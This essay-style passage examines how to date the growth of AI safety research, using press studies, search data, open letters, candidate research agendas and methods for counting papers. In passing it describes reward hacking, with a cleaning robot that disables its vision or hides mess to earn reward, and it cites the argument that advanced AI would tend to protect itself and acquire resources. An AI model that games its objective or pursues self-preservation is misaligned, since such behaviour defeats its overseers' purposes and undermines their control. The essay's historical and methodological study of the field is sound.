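# Measuring the Timing of AI Safety's Growth Through Publications, Workshops and Surveys

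## What is being dated, and why the order matters

AI safety research aims to prevent harm from artificial intelligence. In 2014 a handful of people did it, nearly all at two small institutes, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California and the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford. By 2026 about one in twelve papers at two leading machine-learning conferences dealt with it.

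People who took part in AI safety's growth, and people who have studied it since, disagree about what set it off. Some credit the arrival of research problems that an ordinary computer scientist could work on. Others credit publicity, money, or progress in AI itself. The answer matters to anyone who wants to build up another neglected field, because it affects whether they should write a research agenda, court the press, or look for donors. If progress in AI alone caused the growth, they could do little but wait. Dates can rule out some explanations, since whatever set off the growth must have come before it, but they cannot settle the question alone.

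### The narrow and the broad sense

In the narrow sense, AI safety research is work meant to prevent severe harm from advanced or misaligned AI, where "misaligned" means pursuing something other than what people intended. In the broad sense, it also includes work on the robustness, fairness, explainability and privacy of AI systems in general, such as testing whether an image classifier works on noisy data or finding out why a lending model rejected an applicant.

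The choice between the two senses changes what is being dated. Farquhar's *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (AI Impacts, 2017) used a strict form of the narrow sense. It counted organisations that explicitly worked to reduce existential risk (roughly, the risk of human extinction) from machine superintelligence, and left out people who worked on verification, auditing or transparency for other reasons. *AI safety* (Juric, Sandic and Brcic, 2020) searched publication databases back to 1985 for papers on explainability, fairness, privacy, adversarial robustness, AI ethics and AI policy. Both describe a young field that grew fast in the 2010s, but the people they cover hardly overlap.

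Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, defend the broad sense. They worry that tying safety to existential risk excludes researchers who approach it from other angles, misleads the public about what the field does, and provokes resistance to safety measures among people who doubt the existential predictions. In their mostly peer-reviewed literature, the largest group of papers dealt with noise and outliers in data. This is partly because they searched for AI papers with words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", although they then dropped papers that didn't give the need for safe AI as a motive.

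In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) count a project as AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. They think many safety researchers would agree with this definition if asked, but would still treat work on bias or privacy as marginal. Philosophers distinguish between a manifest concept, which people think they are using, and an operative concept, which actually guides how they apply the word. This distinction matters for measurement because a survey that asks researchers what AI safety is may pick up the manifest concept, while a headcount of people who call themselves safety researchers picks up the operative one.

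No institution defines which work counts as AI safety, either. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared AI safety with AI ethics in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*. They took the ethics papers from two conferences that began in 2018. They found no peer-reviewed conference devoted exclusively to AI safety, so they collected the safety papers from an earlier review and from the output of 35 laboratories and some individual researchers. Anyone who dates the growth of AI safety has to make a similar choice about what to include.

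### Attention, agendas and effort

Used loosely, "interest in AI safety" covers three things that grew: attention, agendas and effort. Attention is notice of AI risk by the press, the public, funders or machine-learning researchers, whether or not they work on it. An agenda is a published document that sets out AI safety research problems for others to work on. Effort is work done on AI safety, which an observer can see only through papers, people or money spent.

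Attention can rise a long way without any effort following. David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher who has worked on AI safety since the 2010s, recalls in *Diary of a Doomer* (2026) that when he told strangers at conferences around 2016 that he was trying to stop AI from killing everyone, they thought that was cool and went back to talking about computer vision. The open mockery he had met earlier had mostly stopped by then, but these people still contributed no effort.

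The standard example of an agenda is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Amodei, Olah and colleagues, which lists five problems it describes as "ready for experimentation today". One is reward hacking, in which a system meets its objective as literally specified but defeats the purpose. For example, a cleaning robot that earns reward for seeing no mess might switch off its own vision. The paper describes the problem in terms that a specialist in reinforcement learning (training by reward) would recognise, and suggests experiments. Krakovna (2016), in *New AI Safety Research Agenda From Google Brain*, welcomed the paper as a milestone in setting concrete research objectives.

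It was not the only candidate for the first agenda. According to Farquhar, MIRI already had a technical agenda in 2014, though it put little emphasis on deep learning, the method behind most recent AI. Critch and Krueger (2020) wrote in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* that they knew of no technical agenda that discussed existential risk explicitly and at length. So the "first agenda" can be dated anywhere from 2014 to 2020, depending on how much discussion of extinction an agenda must include.

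Funding can be a sign of either attention or effort. A donor shows attention by announcing a grant, but the effort comes when a researcher spends the money, often a year or more later.

For all three, the first appearance needs to be distinguished from the take-off. The first appearance is the earliest instance anyone can find, and the take-off is the point at which growth becomes clearly faster than before. For attention to AI risk, the two are decades apart. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need make, provided it was docile enough to stay under control, but very little happened for a long time afterwards. Comparing the first appearance of attention with the take-off of effort will always put attention first, regardless of what caused what, so a fair comparison uses the take-off of both.

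### Four accounts of the growth

According to the tractability account, researchers came to AI safety once there was something they could do. Scott Aaronson, a quantum-computing theorist who took a year's leave to work on safety at OpenAI, gave a personal version of this account in *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism* (2022). He had known the people worried about AI since about 2006 but had kept his distance, because even if a superintelligent AI really might kill everyone, he did not see what he could do about it. He thought a science needs experiments or, failing those, a rigorous mathematical theory, so that its practitioners can tell when they have gone wrong. AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people want, seemed to him to have neither. He changed his mind when systems such as GPT-3, OpenAI's text generator, allowed researchers to try out safety measures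 and see whether they worked. Dario Amodei had taken a similar view some years earlier. According to Jeff Kaufman's summary in *Conversation with Dario Amodei* (2017), Amodei thought researchers could work on safety productively in the same way as on any other area of machine learning.

In a later part of *Diary of a Doomer*, Krueger is surprised that so few AI researchers took up safety out of curiosity, given that it offered the novel, foundational problems that scientists usually love. This is compatible with the tractability account, because foundational problems can be intractable. Aaronson says he stayed away from such problems because there was no experiment to check an answer against. The tractability account is weaker in that Aaronson's story also supports its rivals, since better AI made the experiments possible and an organisation offered him the year's leave.

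On the attention account, public alarm came first and research agendas were written in response. Chris Olah, a lead author on *Concrete Problems*, described the paper this way on the day it was released. In *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, Olah (2016) wrote that the risks had received a lot of public attention, but that most of the discussion had been "very hypothetical and speculative", and that the paper was meant to ground it in real machine-learning research. This is good evidence of how the authors saw their task, but weaker evidence that they would not have written the paper without the publicity. When the Future of Life Institute (2016) asked Amodei in an interview how he came to write it, he began with his own growing interest in safety and a search of the literature.

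Farquhar is often cited in support of this account because he dates the field's growth from the publication of *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book on the dangers of machines smarter than people. However, he uses the book only as a date and does not argue that it caused the growth. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) goes further, describing the attention from the book and from the deep learning revolution together as a rallying cry for talent and funding. It also describes research agendas multiplying as the number of researchers grew. In this sequence people arrive and then write agendas, which reverses part of the order that Olah's remarks suggest.

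The field-building account credits AI safety's growth mainly to funders and organisers. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, by Ahmed and colleagues, studies the AI safety community much as a sociologist studies a laboratory. It argues that the community sustains itself through web forums, careers advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions, backed by large amounts of capital. It describes a hypothetical recruit, a computer science student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence* there, finds the forums, and ends up building language models at a technology company. Many such researchers worked in what Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes as their own intellectual ecosystem, apart from academia, and they could hardly have sustained it without donors.

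Ahmed and colleagues explain how the community develops and maintains itself, not what set off its growth. Farquhar is again the better source for the stronger claim that money moved first, and writes that grants from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, "triggered" the growth of smaller technical projects in 2016. A later episode offers some evidence against this claim. The FTX Future Fund, a large new donor in 2022, collapsed within the year along with the cryptocurrency exchange behind it, but Ahmed and colleagues report that the community was still going strong. This evidence is suggestive at most, because other donors remained.

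The last account is the progress account, in which advances in AI drive everything else. In Juric and colleagues' version, better performance leads to wide use, which has unforeseen effects, which in turn raise public concern about safety. They also attribute the growth of several research topics, including explainability and adversarial robustness, mainly to near-term applications in areas such as transport and medicine. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh similarly link deep learning to the papers they collected, but they call the link an assumption and do not test it. Krueger argues that after 2020 the field took up alignment because alignment methods made large language models useful, and so commercially valuable. This explanation does not require public concern. Research agendas can also follow advances in AI. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) offered a new list of problems "ready for research"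 in response to the hazards of recent large-scale models.

Each account implies an order of events, and for each there is an order that would embarrass it.

| Account | Named holder | Order it predicts | Order that would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tractability | Aaronson | Workable problems, then effort; public attention at any time | Effort takes off before workable problems exist |
| Attention | Olah | Attention, then agendas, then effort | Agendas appear while attention is still flat |
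| Field-building | Ahmed and colleagues | Grants and organisations, then effort | Effort takes off before the grants and programmes reach anyone |
| Progress | Juric and colleagues | Advances in AI, then attention, agendas, money and effort | Effort takes off with no recent advance in AI |

The tractability and attention accounts are hard to tell apart because both allow an agenda to precede the effort, so a rise in papers after 2016 would fit either. To separate them, we have to check whether attention had already risen when work on the agenda began. Dates can hardly refute the progress account. Deep learning has advanced almost without pause since 2012, so some impressive result precedes nearly any take-off. Such a result could also have caused both the attention and the agendas that followed it.

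### Two periods

The question needs separate answers for about 2014 to 2017 and for the years after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. In the earlier period the field started from almost nothing, so it makes sense to ask which of its parts came first. By late 2022 it already had agendas, donors, organisations and many researchers, so the only thing left to date is a change in how fast it grew.

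The forces shaping the field had also changed. *Timeline of AI safety*, a chronology of the field, treats 2013 to 2022 as the years in which safety entered the mainstream and begins a new era with ChatGPT. Governments then became involved, holding an international summit in November 2023 and setting up state safety institutes in Britain and the United States. The meaning of safety work shifted too. Once alignment methods had become part of making a product work, Krueger found it hard to separate safety research from research on making AI more capable. A count of "alignment" papers in 2024 may therefore include work that nobody would have called safety research in 2016.

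ChatGPT's release is a good date for the change among the public but a less accurate one for researchers. Krueger says the surge in practical alignment work began in 2020, and by 2022 he was hearing professors express serious concern about human extinction. Aaronson joined OpenAI's safety work months before ChatGPT came out. If their experience was typical, part of the growth that people credit to ChatGPT began before its release.

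The four accounts also cover different years. Olah wrote in 2016 about the publicity of the preceding two years or so, and Juric and colleagues had data only to 2019. Aaronson was explaining a change that he placed between about 2019 and 2022, and GPT-3 cannot explain why people entered the field in 2015. Some of the apparent disagreement about the cause may come from this difference in periods.

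## Choosing dates for attention and for research agendas

To find out whether attention or research agendas came first, a researcher has to date both. Dating attention requires choosing something to count, such as newspaper articles, web searches or signatures on public letters, and dating agendas requires deciding which document was the first to qualify as one. The choice of document matters more because it can change which came first.

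### Press coverage up to 2016

Fast and Horvitz (2016), in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, searched every article that the New York Times published between January 1986 and mid-2016, more than three million in all, and extracted over 8,000 paragraphs that contained "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot". Three paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, read each paragraph, rated how relevant it was to AI and how optimistic it was, and ticked any hopes and concerns from a list that it expressed. One of the concerns was loss of control, meaning people losing control of powerful AI systems. An article counted as expressing a concern if at least one worker ticked that concern for at least one of its paragraphs. For each year, Fast and Horvitz divided the number of articles expressing a given concern by the number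 of articles about AI.

The share of all articles that mentioned AI fell after 1987, reached its lowest point in 1995 and rose steeply from late 2009. Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the thirty years. The share of AI articles that mentioned fear of losing control more than tripled from its 1980s level. Because coverage of AI also grew after 2009, the number of these articles must have grown faster than their share.

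Fast and Horvitz date this rise only to "recent years". Their examples range from a 2009 report that computer scientists were debating limits on research that might lead to loss of human control, to a 2015 article on the worries of Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking. They also trained a classifier on the labelled paragraphs and found a similar trend in public Reddit posts from 2010 to 2015 that mentioned artificial intelligence. The rise in worry therefore falls between 2009 and 2015.

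The data are too sparse to do better. Thirty years of articles contain only 231 mentions of loss of control, fewer than eight a year, so a single film or a few remarks by a celebrity could change a yearly figure substantially. The labels are also lenient, since one worker's vote was enough. When Fast and Horvitz checked the labels for military uses of AI, 81% of the paragraphs ticked by at least one worker expressed that concern. If the same rate held for loss of control, about one in five of the 231 mentions would be spurious. Requiring two votes in the military check removed the false positives but lost 41% of the genuine cases.

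They say the cause of the 2009 rise in AI coverage is unclear, but note that it followed a revival of neural networks and a front-page story about a meeting at Asilomar, California, where AI researchers had discussed the long-term future of their field. Horvitz co-chaired the panel behind that meeting. If the story did help start the rise, some of the press attention began with researchers.

Other press studies give a later date. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) reviews several and finds that most put the start of the increase between 2014 and 2016. In one of them, about 40% of all mentions of AI from 1991 to 2018 came from the final year. The studies use different newspapers, but the year in which each series ends may affect the date as much. A quantity that grows by a steady percentage each year always seems to bend upwards near the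 end of its chart, so a study that ends in 2018 will tend to show a later take-off than one that ends in 2016. Plotting the series on a logarithmic scale would remove this illusion, because steady percentage growth then makes a straight line.

### Press, searches and letters since ChatGPT

The date for the second period is hardly in doubt. Ryazanov and colleagues collected 5,846 articles mentioning AI from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites, covering the six months before and the six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The monthly average rose from 132 articles to 842, a factor of 6.4, although they describe the rise as tenfold in their abstract. They found the articles through Google searches, which may favour recent pages, so the true factor could be somewhat smaller.

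The researchers then used software that identifies the kind of situation a sentence describes, such as a warning, and labels its speaker and topic. The share of articles with at least one danger-related label rose from 37.7% before ChatGPT to 44.8% after. Multiplying these shares by the average number of articles per month gives about 50 such articles a month before ChatGPT and about 380 after. Most of that increase came from there being more articles about AI, and only a little from the higher share with danger-related labels.

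Much of the danger also fell outside AI safety in the narrow sense. Two annotators each read 400 of the danger-related sentences and found that the share presenting AI as the source of the danger rose from about a third to about two thirds. Many of the new sentences concerned fraud, abuse or cheating in exams. Broad or unspecified threats from AI roughly doubled, to nearly 30% of the sentences. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024) found a similar split in the Swedish press. From January 2023, articles about short-term risks multiplied, those about long-term risks rose modestly, and most articles made no argument about risk. Attention to extinction or loss of control probably rose much less than attention to AI.

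The choice of search terms can create part of a rise. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) draws on 12,385 articles about AI risks from 105 news sites in six countries, nearly two thirds of them from the United States. Its search terms include "ChatGPT" and "Stable Diffusion", names that nobody used before 2022. These terms make sense for a survey of what the press in different countries worries about, but using them to date a take-off would be a mistake. The list would find more articles in later years simply because more of its terms could match.

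Search volume is a more direct measure of what the public wants to know, but Google Trends, the usual source, publishes only relative volumes. Stewart (2023) worked around this in *How popular is ChatGPT?* by comparing searches about AI with searches for Taylor Swift. Relative volumes make it hard to date changes in interest because one very large peak makes everything before it look small. On a chart that includes 2023, the interest of 2014 to 2016 nearly disappears, although it may have mattered a great deal to a field of a few dozen people. The series can also jump for no obvious reason. Searches for "AI risk" and "AI safety" rose sharply on 5 June 2025, stayed high for eight weeks and fell back to their old trend on 2 August. Public worry does not usually start and stop so abruptly, so the jump may come from the way Google counted searches or from automated traffic.

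Fortune (2026) reported that a warning Jacob Coxon posted in 2026 drew over 100 million views within days, against 6.1 million for a nearly identical one that Jan Leike wrote on leaving OpenAI in May 2024. But in February 2026, Mrinank Sharma's warning on leaving Anthropic had drawn only about a million views in 48 hours. Because view counts varied so much within a single year, they are better evidence of which posts spread widely than of a trend.

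Public letters are useful because they have exact dates. On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute called for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, and on 30 May hundreds of experts signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Signature counts are less useful, because they keep growing and people signed the letters in support of different requests. More than 30,000 people signed the call for a pause, and a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence has over 134,000 signatures.

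A signature can also show less concern than it seems to. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, signed both a January 2015 letter that asked for more research on making AI robust and beneficial and the 2023 statement on extinction. But he left Google to speak freely about the dangers only in May 2023. His 2015 signature shows that he approved of safety research, but it doesn't date the start of his alarm.

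### The candidate agendas

The oldest candidates are papers from the 2000s, whose dates come from *Timeline of AI safety*. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute that became MIRI, released version 1.0 of *Creating Friendly AI* on 15 June 2001, when the institute's mission was to build a friendly, self-improving AI. In 2003 Bostrom introduced the paperclip maximiser, an imagined machine that would turn everything it could reach into paperclips because making them was its only goal. Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that any sufficiently advanced AI would tend to protect itself and gather resources. That year Yudkowsky also contributed a chapter on AI to a book about global catastrophic risks.

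These writings raise the problem of how to give a powerful machine a goal it can safely pursue, but it is doubtful whether they set problems for others to work on, as an agenda must. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, by Critch and Krueger, lists Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter as further reading on existential risk. Its separate list of related research agendas, ordered by year, begins with MIRI's.

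MIRI announced its new technical research agenda on 23 December 2014 in *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014). In the agenda itself, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (2014), Soares and Fallenstein asked how to build an agent that reliably pursues the goals it is given, how to specify beneficial goals formally, and how to make sure the agent helps its programmers correct their mistakes. They chose topics that few others were studying and on which they thought people could make progress immediately. They left out program verification, for example, which seemed crucial to them, because it already had a lively research community.

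Most of the problems Soares and Fallenstein posed are mathematical. The standard theory of how an ideal agent learns treats the agent as separate from its environment and feeds it one observation at a time. A real machine is part of the world it is learning about, and they asked how that changes the learning problem. Another problem concerns a machine whose goal is to increase the amount of diamond in the world, with diamond defined by its atomic structure. If the machine comes to model the world in terms of quantum physics, it is unclear how it should find the atoms its goal refers to. Soares and Fallenstein compared their project to Claude Shannon's 1950 description of chess as trees of possible moves, which supplied the concepts for computer chess but not a practical program. So they used "tractable" to mean that a theorist could start work, and a machine-learning engineer would have found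 little to test in their problems.

MIRI first released this agenda as *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*. It announced the present title in July 2016 to distinguish the agenda from a second one about machine learning. Anyone who searches for the present title could easily date the document two years too late.

The next candidate grew out of a conference that the Future of Life Institute held in Puerto Rico from 2 to 5 January 2015. It brought together leading AI researchers, along with economists, lawyers, Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Musk. According to the institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), the organisers admitted no press and aimed to identify promising research directions. Those directions became a research priorities document, which was the basis of the open letter that Hinton signed. *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from Cambridge's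 Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), shows that the letter was public by 11 January, with over 70 AI scientists and safety researchers as signatories.

Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, give the document in its published form. Its short-term priorities take in the effects of AI on jobs, liability for self-driving cars and autonomous weapons, as well as four areas of computer science:

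- verification, or proving that a system meets its formal requirements;
- validity, or making sure that a system which meets them does not still behave badly;
- security against manipulation;
- control, or keeping the ability to correct a system once it is running.

To illustrate validity, they describe a robot vacuum cleaner that is supposed to collect as much dirt as possible, so it keeps emptying its container and cleaning up the same dirt. For the long term, they apply the four areas to systems that might surpass people at most tasks. That discussion cites MIRI's agenda and several of its supporting papers, so the two documents are not independent.

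The research priorities document was both an agenda and an attention event. It listed problems for others to work on, and the accompanying letter showed the press that eminent scientists took the subject seriously. *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (Galef, 2015) announced the letter on 11 January and linked to coverage by 13 outlets, including the BBC and CNBC. Musk's gift of $10 million for research followed within weeks. No before-and-after comparison can separate the two roles, because a researcher who took up one of the problems that spring might have been responding to the document, the publicity or the famous signatories. A chronology therefore has to treat the agenda and the attention as simultaneous. Anyone using the document purely as an agenda should at least leave coverage of the letter out of the attention series.

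The Future of Life Institute's web page for the letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), is dated 28 October 2015. The research priorities document appeared in *AI Magazine* late that year and as a preprint in February 2016. An automatic search could return any of these dates, and the last is more than a year after the press had reported on the letter.

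*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* appeared on 21 June 2016. Its authors worked at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, and two of them, Paul Christiano and Jacob Steinhardt, had been in Puerto Rico. Amodei and colleagues explain their five problems with the cleaning robot already mentioned:

- Avoiding negative side effects: the robot should not knock over a vase because that lets it clean faster.
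- Avoiding reward hacking: it should not cover up a mess in order to be rewarded for a clean room.
- Scalable oversight: it should learn what it may throw away without asking its owner about every object.
- Safe exploration: it may experiment with mopping, but not by putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet.
- Robustness to distributional shift: habits it learned in an office might be dangerous on a factory floor.

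"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" gives the same reason for the work as Olah did, that public discussion had been too speculative, and blames the focus on extreme scenarios such as superintelligent agents with the wrong objectives. It also expects practical safety problems to become more pressing as AI systems learn more by trial and error, work in more complicated surroundings and act with less supervision.

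Amodei gave Conn a more personal history in *Transcript* (2016). At Baidu, a Chinese technology company, he had worked on speech recognition and seen systems trained on clear, unaccented speech fail on accents and background noise. At Google he saw the embarrassment when photo software labelled people of colour as gorillas. Research on such failures was scattered, and much of it predated the recent advances in neural networks. He had also been reading Bostrom and Yudkowsky for some time and found them thought-provoking, but he wanted something between their thinking about the far future and the existing technical work. In a later conversation among Anthropic's co-founders, one co-author called the paper almost a political project and remembered talking to 20 researchers at Google Brain to build support for publishing it. Many people did not take safety seriously at the time, and the co-author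 now thinks the paper worked better as an exercise in building consensus than as a choice of problems.

These recollections support several accounts of the growth. The publicity shaped how the authors framed the paper, and failures in real systems gave them material. The writings of the 2000s had also reached Amodei before he wrote it.

### How the choice of agenda changes the order

The chronology below lists the agendas alongside the events that drew attention to AI or its risks. In March 2016, AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. The win was both a news story and an advance in AI, so it could have prompted both attention and research agendas.

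| Date | Event or document | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| 15 June 2001 | *Creating Friendly AI*, version 1.0 | Early paper |
| 2003 | Bostrom's paperclip maximiser | Early paper |
| 2008 | *The Basic AI Drives*; Yudkowsky's chapter on global risk | Early papers |
| Late 2009 | New York Times coverage of AI starts to rise | Attention |
| July 2014 | *Superintelligence* | Attention |
| 23 December 2014 | MIRI's technical agenda | Agenda |
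| 2–5 January 2015 | Puerto Rico conference | Attention among researchers |
| By 11 January 2015 | Open letter with research priorities | Agenda and attention |
| March 2016 | AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol | Attention and progress in AI |
| 21 June 2016 | *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* | Agenda |
| 30 November 2022 | ChatGPT | Attention and progress in AI |
| 22 March 2023 | Letter calling for a pause | Attention |
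| 30 May 2023 | Statement on the risk of extinction | Attention |

If *Concrete Problems* counts as the agenda, attention clearly came first. When it appeared, Bostrom's book had been out for almost two years and the open letter for seventeen months, and AlphaGo had won its match three months earlier. *Concrete Problems* also remarks on public discussion, which confirms that it was written for people who had already heard of the issue.

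With MIRI's agenda, the lead shrinks to less than six months. Soares and Fallenstein quote *Superintelligence* in their first paragraph, so they finished the text after seeing the book. But they also describe research already under way, and Farquhar writes in a history for AI Impacts that MIRI followed a focused technical agenda during 2014. Such a document might take a few months to write, so the gap gives little reason to think that the book's publicity prompted it.

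The papers of the 2000s, by contrast, came before public attention, which is usually dated from the publication of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. *Creating Friendly AI* preceded that book by thirteen years and *The Basic AI Drives* by about six. Some of this earlier work also contributed to the later attention, since Bostrom took up Omohundro's argument about self-protection and resources. *Superintelligence* is itself partly a work of research and reviews several methods for specifying a machine's goals.

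A different starting date for attention would change the results again, as the next table shows.

| Agenda | Against New York Times coverage (late 2009) | Against *Superintelligence* (July 2014) | Against ChatGPT (November 2022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Creating Friendly AI* | 8 years earlier | 13 years earlier | 21 years earlier |
| *The Basic AI Drives* | 1 to 2 years earlier | About 6 years earlier | About 14 years earlier |
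| MIRI's agenda | 5 years later | Under 6 months later | 8 years earlier |
| Research priorities | 5 years later | 6 months later | 8 years earlier |
| *Concrete Problems* | 6½ years later | Almost 2 years later | 6½ years earlier |

The 2009 date concerns AI in general, so it is a poor proxy for worry about AI risk. ChatGPT and the 2023 letters came after every candidate date, so they cannot explain any of those dates and are relevant only to the faster growth in the second period.

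The reversal also depends on treating the papers of the 2000s as research agendas. Under the definition used here, MIRI's agenda has the best claim to be the first, which would mean that attention came shortly before research agendas.

### Publication, citation or use in experiments

An analyst who has chosen a document can still date it in more than one way. The argument for using the publication date is that it is usually exact and that outsiders cannot work from a document they have not seen. Some readers also respond to a paper quickly. Krakovna welcomed *Concrete Problems* as a research agenda within a day or so, and Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, a large funder, recommended it on 22 June to anyone who wanted a sense of how tractable the risks were. But four of its authors were his friends and advised Open Philanthropy, and the 20 researchers consulted at Google Brain knew of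 the paper before it came out. The publication date is too late for insiders and probably too early for most other researchers.

Dating an agenda by its first wide citation shows when it reached people outside its authors' circle. *Concrete Problems* eventually did. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) calls it a landmark and uses its five problems as headings, and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) describes it as a commonly cited taxonomy and compares three of its problems with real cases. But no natural threshold separates wide citation from narrow. Papers are also a sign of effort, so if an agenda is dated to when many papers begin to cite it, the agenda and the effort will seem to grow together whatever the cause.

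The date of first use in experiments fits the tractability account best, because it shows that people could work on the problems. For *Concrete Problems*, that date could be placed anywhere from the day of release to late 2017. OpenAI's *Concrete AI safety problems* (2016) mentions, on the day of release, that some of the problems were already being added to OpenAI Gym, a toolkit for training and comparing AI agents. Eight months later, Farquhar still regarded MIRI's agenda as the largest coherent research project and wanted more researchers to take *Concrete Problems* forward. AI Safety Gridworlds followed in late 2017. It is a set of small simulated environments that tests for side effects, among other things, and one of its tasks is to get from one place to another without changing the surroundings irreversibly. Experiments, like citations, are themselves a form of effort. The criterion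 also works badly for MIRI's agenda, because a mathematical problem can attract years of work without a single experiment.

Publication is therefore the safest date for testing whether an agenda set off effort, because it is the only one of these dates that does not already depend on other people's work. Citations are still useful for checking that a document had readers, but they should not determine which document counts as the agenda, because a paper published when people are already interested tends to collect more of them. Picking the most cited candidate would favour *Concrete Problems*, and therefore the conclusion that attention came first.

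## Counting papers

People have most often measured effort on AI safety by counting papers. Their totals range from a few hundred to more than 50,000, and the growth they report starts anywhere from 2003 to 2024. Most of this disagreement comes from choices they made before they started counting.

### How a count works

Counting safety papers requires a definition of safety research. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University, counts research that aims to make AI systems work as intended in real-world conditions with few harmful side effects. This covers robustness, explainability and bias as well as alignment with human values. ETO ordinarily leaves out research agendas, so *Concrete Problems* would probably not count. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) defines safety research much more narrowly, as work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable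 systems against misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. Silva took this definition from the safety policies of leading AI companies. Silva was studying whether safety research deals with harm to Black people, and chose the definition that determines which risks those companies act on.

The person counting then needs a set of papers to search. An index such as Scopus, a commercial database of journals and conference proceedings, goes back decades but holds only part of what researchers write. A conference publishes a complete list of its papers, so it is easy to work out what share concern safety, but the list leaves out preprints, reports and blog posts. Juric and colleagues warn that a considerable amount of interesting safety work is never published in a peer-reviewed outlet. They also mention that MIRI decided to keep most of its research private, so no count can include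 it.

Searching for keywords is the easiest way to pick out safety papers. Azmi, Abdul Rahim and Hassan (2025), in *Global Trends and Governance Insights in AI Safety*, searched Scopus for "AI safety" or "safe AI" in titles, abstracts and keywords. They analysed 608 publications from 1995 to June 2025, almost 82% of them from 2021 or later. The search misses relevant papers that use neither phrase, so part of this rise may come from researchers adopting these phrases for work they were already doing. Keywords can also match irrelevant papers. "Alignment", for example, can mean lining up two images, so Silva used a language model to read each title and abstract.

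Safety papers can be identified by their citations instead of their vocabulary. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* started with about 350 papers, collected some 8,000 that cited at least three of them, and used Anthropic's model Claude to pick out about 3,000 on safety. Because papers cite earlier work, this method finds papers that came after the starting ones and misses those that came before. The compiler expects gaps especially in 2020 and 2021.

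Other researchers choose papers by hand, often from the websites of known laboratories. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found 1,397 of their 1,780 safety papers that way and acknowledge that this method may have biased their selection. A list of laboratories made in 2025 favours those prominent by then, which could make the early field look smaller than it was.

A selection method's precision is the share of the papers it selects that are about safety, and its recall is the share of all safety papers that it selects. ETO's *Documentation* gives both for its classifier, a program that sorts articles automatically. ETO staff labelled 2,806 articles by hand, and when other researchers labelled 256 of them again, the two sets of labels agreed 75% of the time. Measured against the staff's labels, the classifier had a precision of 73% and a recall of 80%. So for every 100 articles it selected, about 27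 were wrong, and it missed about 18 others. The two errors nearly cancel in the total. However, ETO took some of the labelled articles from safety-related conferences and workshops, so false positives may be more common in the whole database, where safety articles are rarer.

Errors distort the early years of a series most, and those are the years that matter for dating a take-off. If a classifier wrongly labels one ordinary paper in 500 as safety research, it will produce about five false positives among 2,700 papers. That would be more than half the total in a year with nine papers labelled as safety research. Among 12,000 papers it will produce about 24, which would hardly affect a total of a thousand.

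The next step is to divide safety papers by all papers at the same conferences in the same year, which corrects for the growth of the conferences. According to *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026), five leading AI conferences published 1,206 papers in 2014 and 12,026 in 2024. One of the five did not meet in 2014, which exaggerates the rise a little. Even if a topic's share of these papers had stayed constant, the number of papers on it would have grown about tenfold.

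Finally, anyone counting papers must choose a date for each one. Authors often post a preprint when they finish a paper, a conference accepts it some months later, and formal publication can take years. *Cheating Death in Damascus*, a paper on decision theory, was available by 2017 but was not formally published until 2020.

The lag is shorter at the main machine-learning conferences. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) meets in spring and takes submissions the previous autumn. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) meets in July and takes them around the end of January, and NeurIPS meets in December and takes them in May. A conference year therefore covers papers finished between the previous autumn and that May, and the research behind them started earlier. These conferences accept only 20% to 30% of submissions, so many papers are delayed by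 a rejection or two. Moving a conference date back by about a year shows roughly when researchers did the work.

### Counts in the broad sense

Juric and colleagues searched Scopus, Web of Science and Google Scholar in January 2020. They wrote a separate query for each topic and adjusted it on Scopus until about 90% of a sample of the results were relevant. They call this percentage purity, which is the same as precision. It does not measure how many relevant papers the queries missed.

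They found a significant increase in research since 2015, driven mainly by work on interpretability and explainability. But research on AI ethics grew steadily from 2003 and much faster from 2010, while there was no significant volume of AI policy research until 2018.

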